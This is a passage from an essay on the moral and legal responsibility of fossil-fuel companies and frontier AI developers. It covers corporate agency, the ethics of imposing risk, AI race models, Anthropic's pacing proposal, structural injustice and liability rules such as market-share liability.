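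Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that members have more control than this suggests, because they can vote strategically. If Director A anticipates the result and falsely calls the tests unreliable, that condition fails by two votes to one and the release stops. A director who could have done this and didn't is partly responsible for the result. This reply is convincing for three people in one room, but less so for a company in which separate teams approve the tests, the security and the filters, and nobody sees all three reports. Even there, somebody designed the approval process, and List accepts that an organisation's founders and designers can share the blame for what it does.

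### Blaming something that feels nothing

Velasquez (2003) argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* that individual members always cause whatever a company does, and that companies have only "as if" intentions. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be 20 °C, but don't think it deserves blame when the room is cold. List accepts that even a thermostat meets the minimum definition of an agent, since it registers the temperature and acts to reach a target. In his account, a company differs from a thermostat because it can make moral judgements.

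The philosopher David Rönnegard makes the simpler objection, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Corporations Are Not People Too*, that a responsible agent must be aware of its choices to be their author, and a corporate structure isn't aware of anything. He also thinks punishing companies lets guilty people escape. Goldman Sachs paid $550 million for misleading investors, about 4 per cent of the previous year's profits, although no "disembodied corporate entity" had told its managers to mislead them. Rönnegard would rather prosecute the managers, who can experience punishment and so have a reason to avoid it. In *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* (2024), he proposes that business ethics draw more on political philosophy and the rule of law when dealing with companies' behaviour.

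List agrees that companies feel nothing. He infers that they have no rights of their own, only those that people benefit from giving them, but he does not think responsibility requires feelings. Whether he is right depends on what blame is for. Blaming a company is pointless if the aim is to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, but not if the aim is to get it to admit a fault, repair the damage and behave differently. A company can do all three, sometimes more thoroughly than a person can.

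Blaming only individuals can also leave nobody answerable. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank after leaving Zeebrugge, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was careless at every level, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List calls this a "responsibility gap". But he warns that a gap doesn't prove the company is to blame, because some disasters are nobody's fault. The company is to blame only if it meets the three conditions.

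That creates an awkward incentive, since a company might escape blame by being too disorganised to make moral judgements. List therefore suggests requiring powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show that they meet the conditions before they receive a licence. An AI developer with no procedure for weighing the dangers of its models would then be unfit to operate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes another objection, that blaming a group is unfair to members who did nothing wrong. A fine on ExxonMobil, for example, could reduce the pension of a retired teacher whose fund owns its shares. That is a good reason to choose penalties carefully, but it doesn't show that the company is blameless.

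Neither side excuses the people in charge. List holds that managers, directors and shareholders can all be responsible for the parts they knowingly play. If a board of nine votes unanimously for a reckless project, each director can truthfully say that changing one vote would have made no difference. List suggests that a better test is whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes large enough to approve the project. Any five votes would have been enough, and each director's vote is necessary to some set of five. Recognising the company's guilt therefore means blaming it as well as the individuals.

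### What 82 million expected deaths leaves out

The simplest way to judge a risk is to multiply the size of the possible harm by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefits. Suppose that an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people in the world:

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths

A 1 per cent chance of human extinction would mean about 82 million expected deaths, nearly the population of Germany. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, but even a chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean 820,000 expected deaths. On this expected-harm view, a developer can act wrongly long before anyone is hurt, and it needs an enormous benefit to justify even a small chance of extinction.

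Yet the 82 million is an expected number of deaths, and the only possible outcomes are that everyone dies or nobody does. If a pollutant gave each person a separate 1 per cent chance of dying, the expected number would be the same, but the actual number of deaths would almost certainly be close to 82 million.

| | 1% chance that everyone dies | Separate 1% chance for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million |
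| Risk to each person | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that anyone dies | 1% | Almost 100% |
| Survivors if the worst happens or the pollutant spreads | None | About 8.1 billion |

Survivors of the pollution could compensate the victims' families, punish the polluter and ban the chemical, but after extinction nobody could do any of this, and no later generations would be born. The figure of 82 million excludes those generations because it counts only people alive today. Someone might still prefer the first gamble because it will probably kill nobody. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

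The figure also doesn't show who bears the risk and who profits from it. *Risk Ethics* points out that in a utilitarian calculation, a large enough gain to one person can justify any loss to another. Such a calculation also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on somebody else. An executive who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death in return for a fortune may be foolish, but imposing the same chance on everybody else is much worse.

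The people exposed to these risks have not consented to them. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that risks to society as a whole, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, tend to be involuntary. No one can ask 8.2 billion people individually whether they accept a danger from AI, so any consent would have to come through governments, and most of the world's people have no vote in the countries where the leading developers work.

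### A right not to be put at risk

If people have a right not to be killed, they might also have a right not to be exposed to a chance of being killed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small that chance could be and still violate their rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive to the shops, because every journey could kill a pedestrian, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. According to Stockholm University, Nozick considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them and compensating people whose rights they eventually violate, and neither solution is entirely satisfactory. Compensation would not work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

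*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two other ways to avoid paralysis. One is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that avoiding paralysis would require such a threshold, but it is hard to say where to set it. Britain's safety regulator has treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial site should normally impose on a member of the public. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over a decade is about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times that limit.

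Another weakness of thresholds is that small risks add up. Suppose the threshold for a whole decade is a 1 per cent risk, and ten companies each impose an independent risk of 0.9 per cent. By this standard, none violates anyone's rights, but the total risk is 1 − 0.991^10, or 8.6 per cent. The same reasoning would clear a small coal company whose emissions do little damage by themselves.

Holm's other strategy is to treat the right as real but not absolute. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who takes this approach, allows others to override a person's right against a risk if the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, and nearly everyone gains from having roads. Frontier AI doesn't clearly pass this test, because most people pose no comparable danger to the developers and have no guaranteed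 share of the benefits. A Bangladeshi farmer who has never owned a car could make a similar complaint against an oil company.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone it never harms, because it takes away safe options and so reduces the person's autonomy. If someone hides traps along a woodland path and a walker happens to miss them all, the walker is unhurt but has lost the chance of a safe walk. A danger to the whole world is worse in one respect, because nobody can avoid it by going elsewhere. But most people would make the same choices with or without a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so it is less clear how much autonomy they lose. Oberdiek's account shows why exposing people to a risk can be wrong in itself, but it is not a reliable guide to how serious the wrong is.

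### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is right if it can be justified to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject, as Suikkanen summarises the view. Supporters of this theory, called contractualism, compare people's objections one at a time, so many small complaints can't outweigh a serious one. To apply the theory to risk, they have to specify whether people object before they know how things will turn out ("ex ante") or afterwards ("ex post").

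Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version of contractualism. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Beforehand, the second vaccine is the better prospect for every child, so Frick would permit it. Afterwards, about 1,000 children will have died, and each had a stronger objection to the second vaccine than a child left with a paralysed leg would have had to the first. Rüger rejects Frick's version and argues that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post approach.

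Under Frick's view, a gamble that is good on average isn't always acceptable. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left to live. A 1 per cent chance of imminent extinction reduces each person's life expectancy by 0.4 years, or nearly five months. In return, AI-designed medicines would give nine people in ten an extra six months of life, but the tenth person can't afford them.

Each person who gets the medicine: 0.5 − 0.4 = a gain of 0.1 years

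Each person who doesn't: 0 − 0.4 = a loss of 0.4 years

Every ten people: (9 × 0.1) − 0.4 = a gain of 0.5 years

Going ahead would be acceptable on an expected-harm view that counts only the living. It would not be acceptable on Frick's version, because the tenth person would lose 0.4 years if the developer went ahead, while each of the others would lose only 0.1 if it held back. The developer could make it acceptable on his version too by making sure that everyone received the medicine. Its plans for sharing the benefits therefore affect whether the risk is acceptable, and it can't treat them as charity to consider later.

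### Moral luck

Two people drive home equally drunk. One arrives safely, but the other hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame the second driver more, although the only difference was outside either driver's control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this puzzle famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck".

One response is that results affect how much blame a person deserves. Another is that the drivers were equally reckless, but the second now owes something to the child's family. This response is more plausible because it ties blame to what the drivers chose and still explains why their situations differ.

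In 1980, the oil industry's trade association reassured the public despite a warning of global catastrophe. Nearly all of the predicted harm was still to come, so the industry was like a reckless driver who has not yet hit anyone. If companies could be blamed only after the harm occurred, there would have been nothing to criticise in 1980, which is hard to believe. The same reasoning applies to AI developers now. Developers that took an unjustified risk on the evidence they had will still be to blame, even if their systems turn out to be safe.

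Waiting for the result before assigning blame makes even less sense with extinction, because nobody would be alive to assign it. For the same reason, people can only look back on extinction gambles that humanity survived, so a long run of good results is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears.

### Where oil and AI come apart

The expected-harm view judges both fossil-fuel companies and AI developers by what they could reasonably have predicted when they acted. Much of the harm from oil was close to certain, and researchers have measured part of it, such as the trillions of dollars lost to extreme heat. But the existential risk from AI is much greater, if Toby Ord's estimates are right.

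Rights theorists disagree about whether people have a right not to be exposed to unjustified risk or only a right not to be actually harmed. Hansson and Oberdiek hold that exposing people to danger without adequate justification wrongs them, so both industries could already be guilty. If people have only a right not to be actually harmed, oil companies would be at fault now, but AI developers would be at fault only after a catastrophe, which would be too late to do any good if the catastrophe were extinction.

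The disagreement between Frick and Rüger matters more for oil than for AI. One company's emissions add very little to any particular person's risk of dying in a heatwave, but they may make it almost certain that someone will die. Like the second vaccine, they look much worse from the victim's side after the event. Extinction would kill everyone, so the chance that a given person dies is the same as the chance that anyone does, and it matters much less whether people object before or after.

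The ex ante version also has difficulty accounting for what oil companies may owe. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this version cannot explain why victims of risky but beneficial practices should be compensated for the harm they eventually suffer. Suikkanen's own proposal avoids the problem by counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under. Oil companies would have to answer for both, while AI developers, on the existential charge, would so far have to answer only for the risks.

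The two industries can therefore be equally reckless but have different obligations. An oil company can pay for some of the damage it has done, even decades later. AI developers can compensate the victims of smaller accidents, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but they can meet their responsibility for extinction only by reducing the risk beforehand.

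## Are companies more responsible than their customers, rivals and governments?

A company that admits its business is dangerous can still say somebody else is responsible. Oil companies can point to the motorists who burn their petrol, and AI developers to competitors who would carry on if they stopped. Both can point to governments that permit and encourage what they do, or to an economic system that no single company controls.

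### The people who burn the fuel

Customers produce nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database, so an oil company can say that it only sold people what they wanted. Peter Frumhoff, Richard Heede and Naomi Oreskes argued in a 2015 article in the journal Climatic Change that the large investor-owned producers still bear responsibility because they understood the risk, kept investing in fossil fuels and helped to mislead the public about the science.

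The philosopher Henry Shue has a simpler argument, which would apply even to an honest oil company. He holds that if a product does serious harm when customers use it as intended, its maker must either make it safe or replace it with a safe product. Unlike a kitchen knife, which mostly hurts people when someone misuses it, petrol warms the climate however carefully the customer drives.

Customers still bear some responsibility. In 1993 Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. A family that cooks on bottled gas because it has no electricity bears little blame for its emissions, whereas someone who takes a private jet to a party bears a good deal.

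The jet's passenger also cannot say that one flight is too small to matter. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) includes an example from the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers of their lunches. If each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans, each has obviously harmed somebody. If each takes a single bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could become innocent by changing their method.

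The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that in cases where one person's act seems to make no difference, somebody's act must make one. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering it, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the shop orders one more. Much the same reasoning applies to an airline that adds flights when enough people buy tickets.

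Blaming customers need not reduce the company's blame, because blame has no fixed total. This differs from carbon accounting, where each tonne of CO2 must be assigned only once to avoid counting it twice. If a mechanic knowingly approves failing brakes, and the driver notices the fault but drives anyway, both are to blame for the crash. The company and the customer also differ in what they can change. A commuter with no bus service can't redesign the transport system, while an oil company decides each year where to invest billions of dollars.

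AI developers can rely less on this defence. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer runs it and can refuse the request, whereas an oil company has no control over a tank of petrol after selling it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so its position is closer to the oil company's. A developer cannot blame customers if it loses control of a model it has never released.

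### Businesses that use AI

Many of AI's users are ordinary companies, such as banks and retailers, that build it into their own services. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge AI risks, not whether they manage them. The team collected 539 documents from the 100 largest companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model searched for passages that recognised any of 24 risks, and people checked the results.

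Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Of the 96 companies in the top 100 that deploy AI, 41 mentioned discrimination. None of the 100 mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 specialists had put it among the most severe risks. The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI said more overall. Eleven acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

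A company's failure to mention AI risks does not prove that it neglects them. In the same sample, 71 companies reported some measure against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that named a risk. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the team drew it up in December 2025. Anthropic's prospectus would have counted as acknowledging several risks that almost no other company mentioned.

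The specialists assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer. The hospital did not train the model, but it chose to use it, and it can check whether the model works on patients with darker skin. It cannot check whether the developer might lose control of its next model. A deployer is therefore responsible for its own use of AI, and perhaps for asking its supplier difficult questions, while the developer is responsible for the dangers that only it can examine.

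### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The argument about rivals is much older than the AI industry. Glover discussed it in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The paper opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work otherwise.

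A company that refuses to do harmful work usually prevents some of the harm, because a replacement would rarely do exactly the same work at the same time. When an oil company leaves a million barrels a day in the ground, the price rises, so rivals pump more and customers use less. If rivals replace 600,000 of those barrels, the world still burns 400,000 fewer. Selling the oilfield makes no difference if the buyer pumps just as much. When an AI developer stops, a rival might reach the same capability six months later, which would give the world six more months before that capability exists.

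Refusing can also influence other people, setting off chain reactions that Glover called "spirals". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of voting for a party that is bound to lose this time, so that its supporters don't give up and weaken it further. A developer that cuts its safety testing can start the opposite kind of spiral, in which other developers cut theirs too.

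Fairness also matters. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, who have to push harder, but that a non-voter burdens nobody. The Pomona notes reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it costs the others nothing. The charge of unfairness would be strong against a developer that raced ahead while its rivals had paused, but it is weaker while nobody has paused.

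Some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them anyway. A contract killer is still a murderer if another killer was waiting for the job. Being replaceable is therefore a better argument that a company's refusal would achieve little than that the company is blameless if it goes ahead. To use replaceability as a justification, a company has to show that its own participation makes the outcome safer.

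### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of competition to develop the first powerful AI. It has four ingredients:

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between zero and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (*s*) runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the winner's AI works without a disaster.
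- The score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.6, that both know this, and that enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. B can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting A win would give B only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B takes the risk. A has to lower its safety until B no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.4:

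A's score: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

Safety at which B matches that score: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

B's payoff if it wins: 0.2

B's payoff if A wins: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

When capabilities are public, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here A wins with a safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Both teams would do better if they agreed on full safety. Team A would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1. Team B's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, even though it would still lose.

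Armstrong and colleagues do not consider the case where A binds itself to full safety while the others remain free to race, but the outcome can be worked out from their rules. If B is the only rival, it only has to cut its safety to just under 0.8 to overtake A, so the danger falls to about 20 per cent. If a team C with a capability of 0.5 is also racing, B has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead of C.

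| What the teams do | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | A | 60% |
| Everyone agrees on full safety | A | 0% |
| A alone commits to full safety, and B is its only rival | B | About 20% |
| A alone commits to full safety, and B and C race | B | 80% |

Whether a company is right to say it can't slow down alone therefore depends on how closely its rivals are competing with one another and on the size of its own lead. If A were 0.4 ahead of B instead of 0.2, racing would carry a 20 per cent risk, and leaving the race to B would double that risk.

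Sharing the winnings is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If A and B value those causes as highly as their own success, a pledge of 60 per cent cuts the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, at which A's lead is large enough for full safety. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

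The model is useful for showing how sensible decisions by each team can add up to a disaster, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of that work improves the product, and it allows each team only one choice. It also implies that the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this by arguing that teams will cut corners if they learn they are close, but may compete less if they learn they are far apart.

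Secrecy looks worse once companies can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. Keeping to a slower pace is harder for them when capabilities are hidden. The firms can end up racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high, because each would suffer from the disaster too. If that is right, an executive who believes the danger is very high has a selfish reason to stop racing.

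Some evidence suggests that competition affects people much as it affects the teams in these models, though people do not always behave like those teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Playing a game in a study is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that companies that have fallen behind may also be more likely to take risks with safety.

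### Can Anthropic slow down alone?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's research. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days earlier.

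Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan that September. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei says that this will need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
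3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Pacing would still let companies train models. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

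*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei also explains how the "race to the top" is supposed to work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

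According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will host evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will pace its research only if the rest of the industry does too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by racing to the frontier to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race as well. He thinks this is a bad trade for the world, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The strategy also does not strictly require Anthropic to lead, since Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepts that a company in second place can still set an example.

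Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because governments force them to. He expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and well-paid ones to depend on Anthropic's backers. METR refuses money from AI companies, which addresses part of this criticism but doesn't close the gap in pay.

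Rivals responded as they should in a race to the top, which gives Amodei some support. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the proposal, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman also said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The company had also just had to explain the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have made the same promise without Amodei's essay.

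Rivals' support for a slowdown also weakens the excuse that they would carry on regardless. If the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind want to slow down, the main obstacles are agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers worry about losing the lead to Chinese companies. That worry would justify keeping some lead, but it doesn't show how large the lead has to be.

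Anthropic probably can't set the speed of the whole industry, but it can set its own. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a few extra months should be worth something. Whether Anthropic's restraint would gain those months depends on how OpenAI responded, as the example with three teams suggests. A promise to slow down for a fixed period, and for longer if OpenAI joined in, would test this while limiting Anthropic's losses. Shareholders have been warned that this could happen, since the prospectus says that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

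Companies in other industries have rarely persuaded anyone that competition justified their conduct. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The rivalry helps to explain Boeing's conduct, but few people would accept it as an excuse.

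### Governments that own or promote the companies

State-owned companies produced more than half of the world's fossil and cement CO2 in 2024, so the blame placed on "corporations" may belong to governments instead. In January 2024 the Saudi energy ministry ordered Saudi Aramco to drop a plan to raise its maximum output from 12 million barrels a day to 13 million. A company under such orders cannot freely choose its production capacity, and having a real choice is one of List's conditions for holding any agent responsible. The Saudi government is therefore mainly responsible for that decision.

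A state can own a company without controlling each of its decisions. Norway owns about two-thirds of Equinor, but the company's board and managers run the business, and they dropped its target for low-carbon investment. To assign responsibility, it helps to ask who made a particular decision and who could have made a different one. By that test, Equinor's managers resemble BP's more than Aramco's, although the Norwegian government could have used its votes as a shareholder to object. "Corporate responsibility" then means responsibility for the decisions a company is free to make, whoever owns it.

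Governments also promote companies they do not own, by licensing oilfields, subsidising fuel and building roads. President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. The American position has been less consistent than Trump's remark suggests. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

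A government that encourages a dangerous business shares the blame for it, but a company is still responsible for what it chooses to do with the government's permission. Nobody in Washington has required Anthropic or OpenAI to train models as fast as they do, and Trump's refusal to impose a slowdown did not stop them from slowing down voluntarily. Following the rules is also a weak defense for those who paid to shape them, as the American Petroleum Institute and the donors to Leading the Future did. Aramco's managers may have a better excuse, because they can't overturn a royal decision by lobbying.

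### Duties without culprits

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought looking for culprits was the wrong approach to many large injustices. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes a single mother, Sandy, who has to move when a developer buys her building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat within reach of her job and faces homelessness. The landlord, letting agents and planners may all have behaved legally and even kindly. Together, people pursuing ordinary aims have created a housing market that puts people like Sandy at risk of homelessness.

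Young called this structural injustice. In her view, everyone who contributes to the structure shares a responsibility to change it, which they can carry out only by acting with others. It is a forward-looking responsibility and does not imply guilt. She suggested four considerations for working out what each person or organisation should do:

- Power is how much influence it has over the structure. ExxonMobil has a great deal, and a motorist very little.
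- Privilege is how much it gains from the structure. A shareholder in Anthropic gains more than a hospital clerk who uses Claude to write letters.
- Interest is how much it stands to gain from change. Victims have the strongest interest, so Young gave them a share of the responsibility too, which many readers find harsh. A farmer facing floods may understand better than anyone what has to change, but has few means of changing it.
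- Collective ability is whether it belongs to a group that can already act together, such as a union, a pension fund or a trade association.

Kemp's list of dangerous organisations leaves out people who could reduce the risks by acting together, such as AI developers' staff and corporate customers. OpenAI employees, for example, protested over Brockman's support for Leading the Future. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn says that on average 90 per cent of companies' emissions are in their supply and value chains, so large firms with net-zero targets have to press their suppliers to cut emissions. Banks and hospitals could make similar demands of AI developers, for instance by buying only models that outsiders have audited. Few are likely to do so while most large companies don't acknowledge the risks.

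Rönn's *The Darwinian Trap* gives another reason to look beyond culprits. He uses "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards behaviour harmful to others. If investors reward whichever developer moves fastest, shutting down the most reckless one leaves the same reward in place for other developers. Kemp would agree with much of this, since he blames races for resources and status as well as the organisations that compete in them. He differs from Young mainly in whom he holds to account and for what.

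Young still thought blame was appropriate when an identifiable person or organisation had done something wrong, as Exxon did when its executives contradicted its scientists. Her own approach works better for ordinary oil sales, to which millions of people contribute, but it can let powerful organisations off too lightly. In the foreword to the same book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who keeps ignoring a forward-looking duty must at some point become guilty of neglecting it. With that correction, Young's approach and Kemp's often lead to criticism of the same companies, because Young's gives so much weight to power.

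### What could replace the product?

A fair account of who is responsible must include what people would lose without the companies' products. Fossil fuels heat homes, run ambulances and help make the fertiliser that feeds billions of people. In 1980 an oil company could reasonably say that the world had no affordable substitute for them. That defence is weaker now because solar power, according to Rönn, has become cheaper than fossil fuel in most places. Rönn gives much of the credit to German subsidies and later to China. Long-distance aircraft and steelworks still lack cheap alternatives, but an oil company can increasingly meet Shue's demand by selling a different kind of energy.

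There is no obvious substitute for an AI that could speed up all medical research. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Existing models, or narrower ones that read scans or design proteins, can provide part of that benefit. To provide the rest and follow Shue's principle, a developer has to make the product itself safe.

Slowing down would only postpone these benefits, but people could die during the delay whom AI would have saved. About 62 million people die each year. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent 82 million expected deaths, more than AI could have prevented in that year even by ending all death. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths, and curing most cancers and heart disease a year sooner might save more lives than that.

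## Can courts make the companies pay?

A company that shares the blame with its customers, rivals and government can still owe money to the people it harms. A successful lawsuit compensates victims, and the prospect of one gives other companies a reason to be careful. But courts developed their rules mainly for accidents with an identifiable victim and a culprit who can afford to pay, and neither climate change nor an AI catastrophe fits that pattern well.

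### What a claimant has to prove

The ordinary legal claim for carelessness is negligence. A diner who sues a restaurant for negligence over bad fish has to prove four things, and each can be hard to prove in climate or AI cases.

1. Duty: the restaurant had to take reasonable care of its diners. An oil company's emissions affect everyone on Earth, and judges hesitate to recognise a duty to billions of strangers. An AI developer owes some care to its users, but it is less clear what it owes to somebody whom a user attacks.

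2. Breach: the kitchen was careless. Selling oil is legal, so claimants often accuse oil companies of misleading the public instead. AI developers have few agreed safety standards, which makes it hard to prove that one of them fell short.

3. Causation: the diner would have stayed well but for the fish, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to count it. Attribution studies can help to show that a loss would not have happened without certain emissions. It is harder to show a close link, because millions of motorists burned the fuel. With chatbots, the user's own decisions come in between.

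4. Damage: the diner really was ill. Cities have repair bills from floods and fires, but nobody has a bill for an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

Causation is already central to private suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. She died in February 2026, and a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* points out that this finding does not establish that the chatbot caused her death. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking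 their medicine, so the family will have to show that she would probably have lived without the advice.

### Sharing a bill by market share

The clearest precedent for holding an industry liable as a group is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell developed cancer after her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES, many of them using the same formula. Decades later, Sindell could not identify which company had made her mother's pills, so she could not prove that any particular one had caused her cancer.

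The court let her sue a group of companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. The judges reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused.

Suppose that claimants prove a loss of $1 billion and one of the companies had 3 per cent of the market:

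3% × $1 billion = $30 million

If the companies in court had only 60 per cent of the market between them, the claimants would collect $600 million and bear the other $400 million themselves. California's court confirmed in 1988 that no company has to pay for the absent ones. Under joint and several liability, a traditional rule for wrongdoers who together cause a single injury, the claimants could instead collect the whole $1 billion from the company with 3 per cent and leave it to pursue the others for their shares.

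A climate case would need another step, because some fires and floods would have happened anyway. If climate change accounts for 40 per cent of a $1 billion wildfire loss, a company responsible for 3 per cent of the warming would owe:

3% × 40% × $1 billion = $12 million

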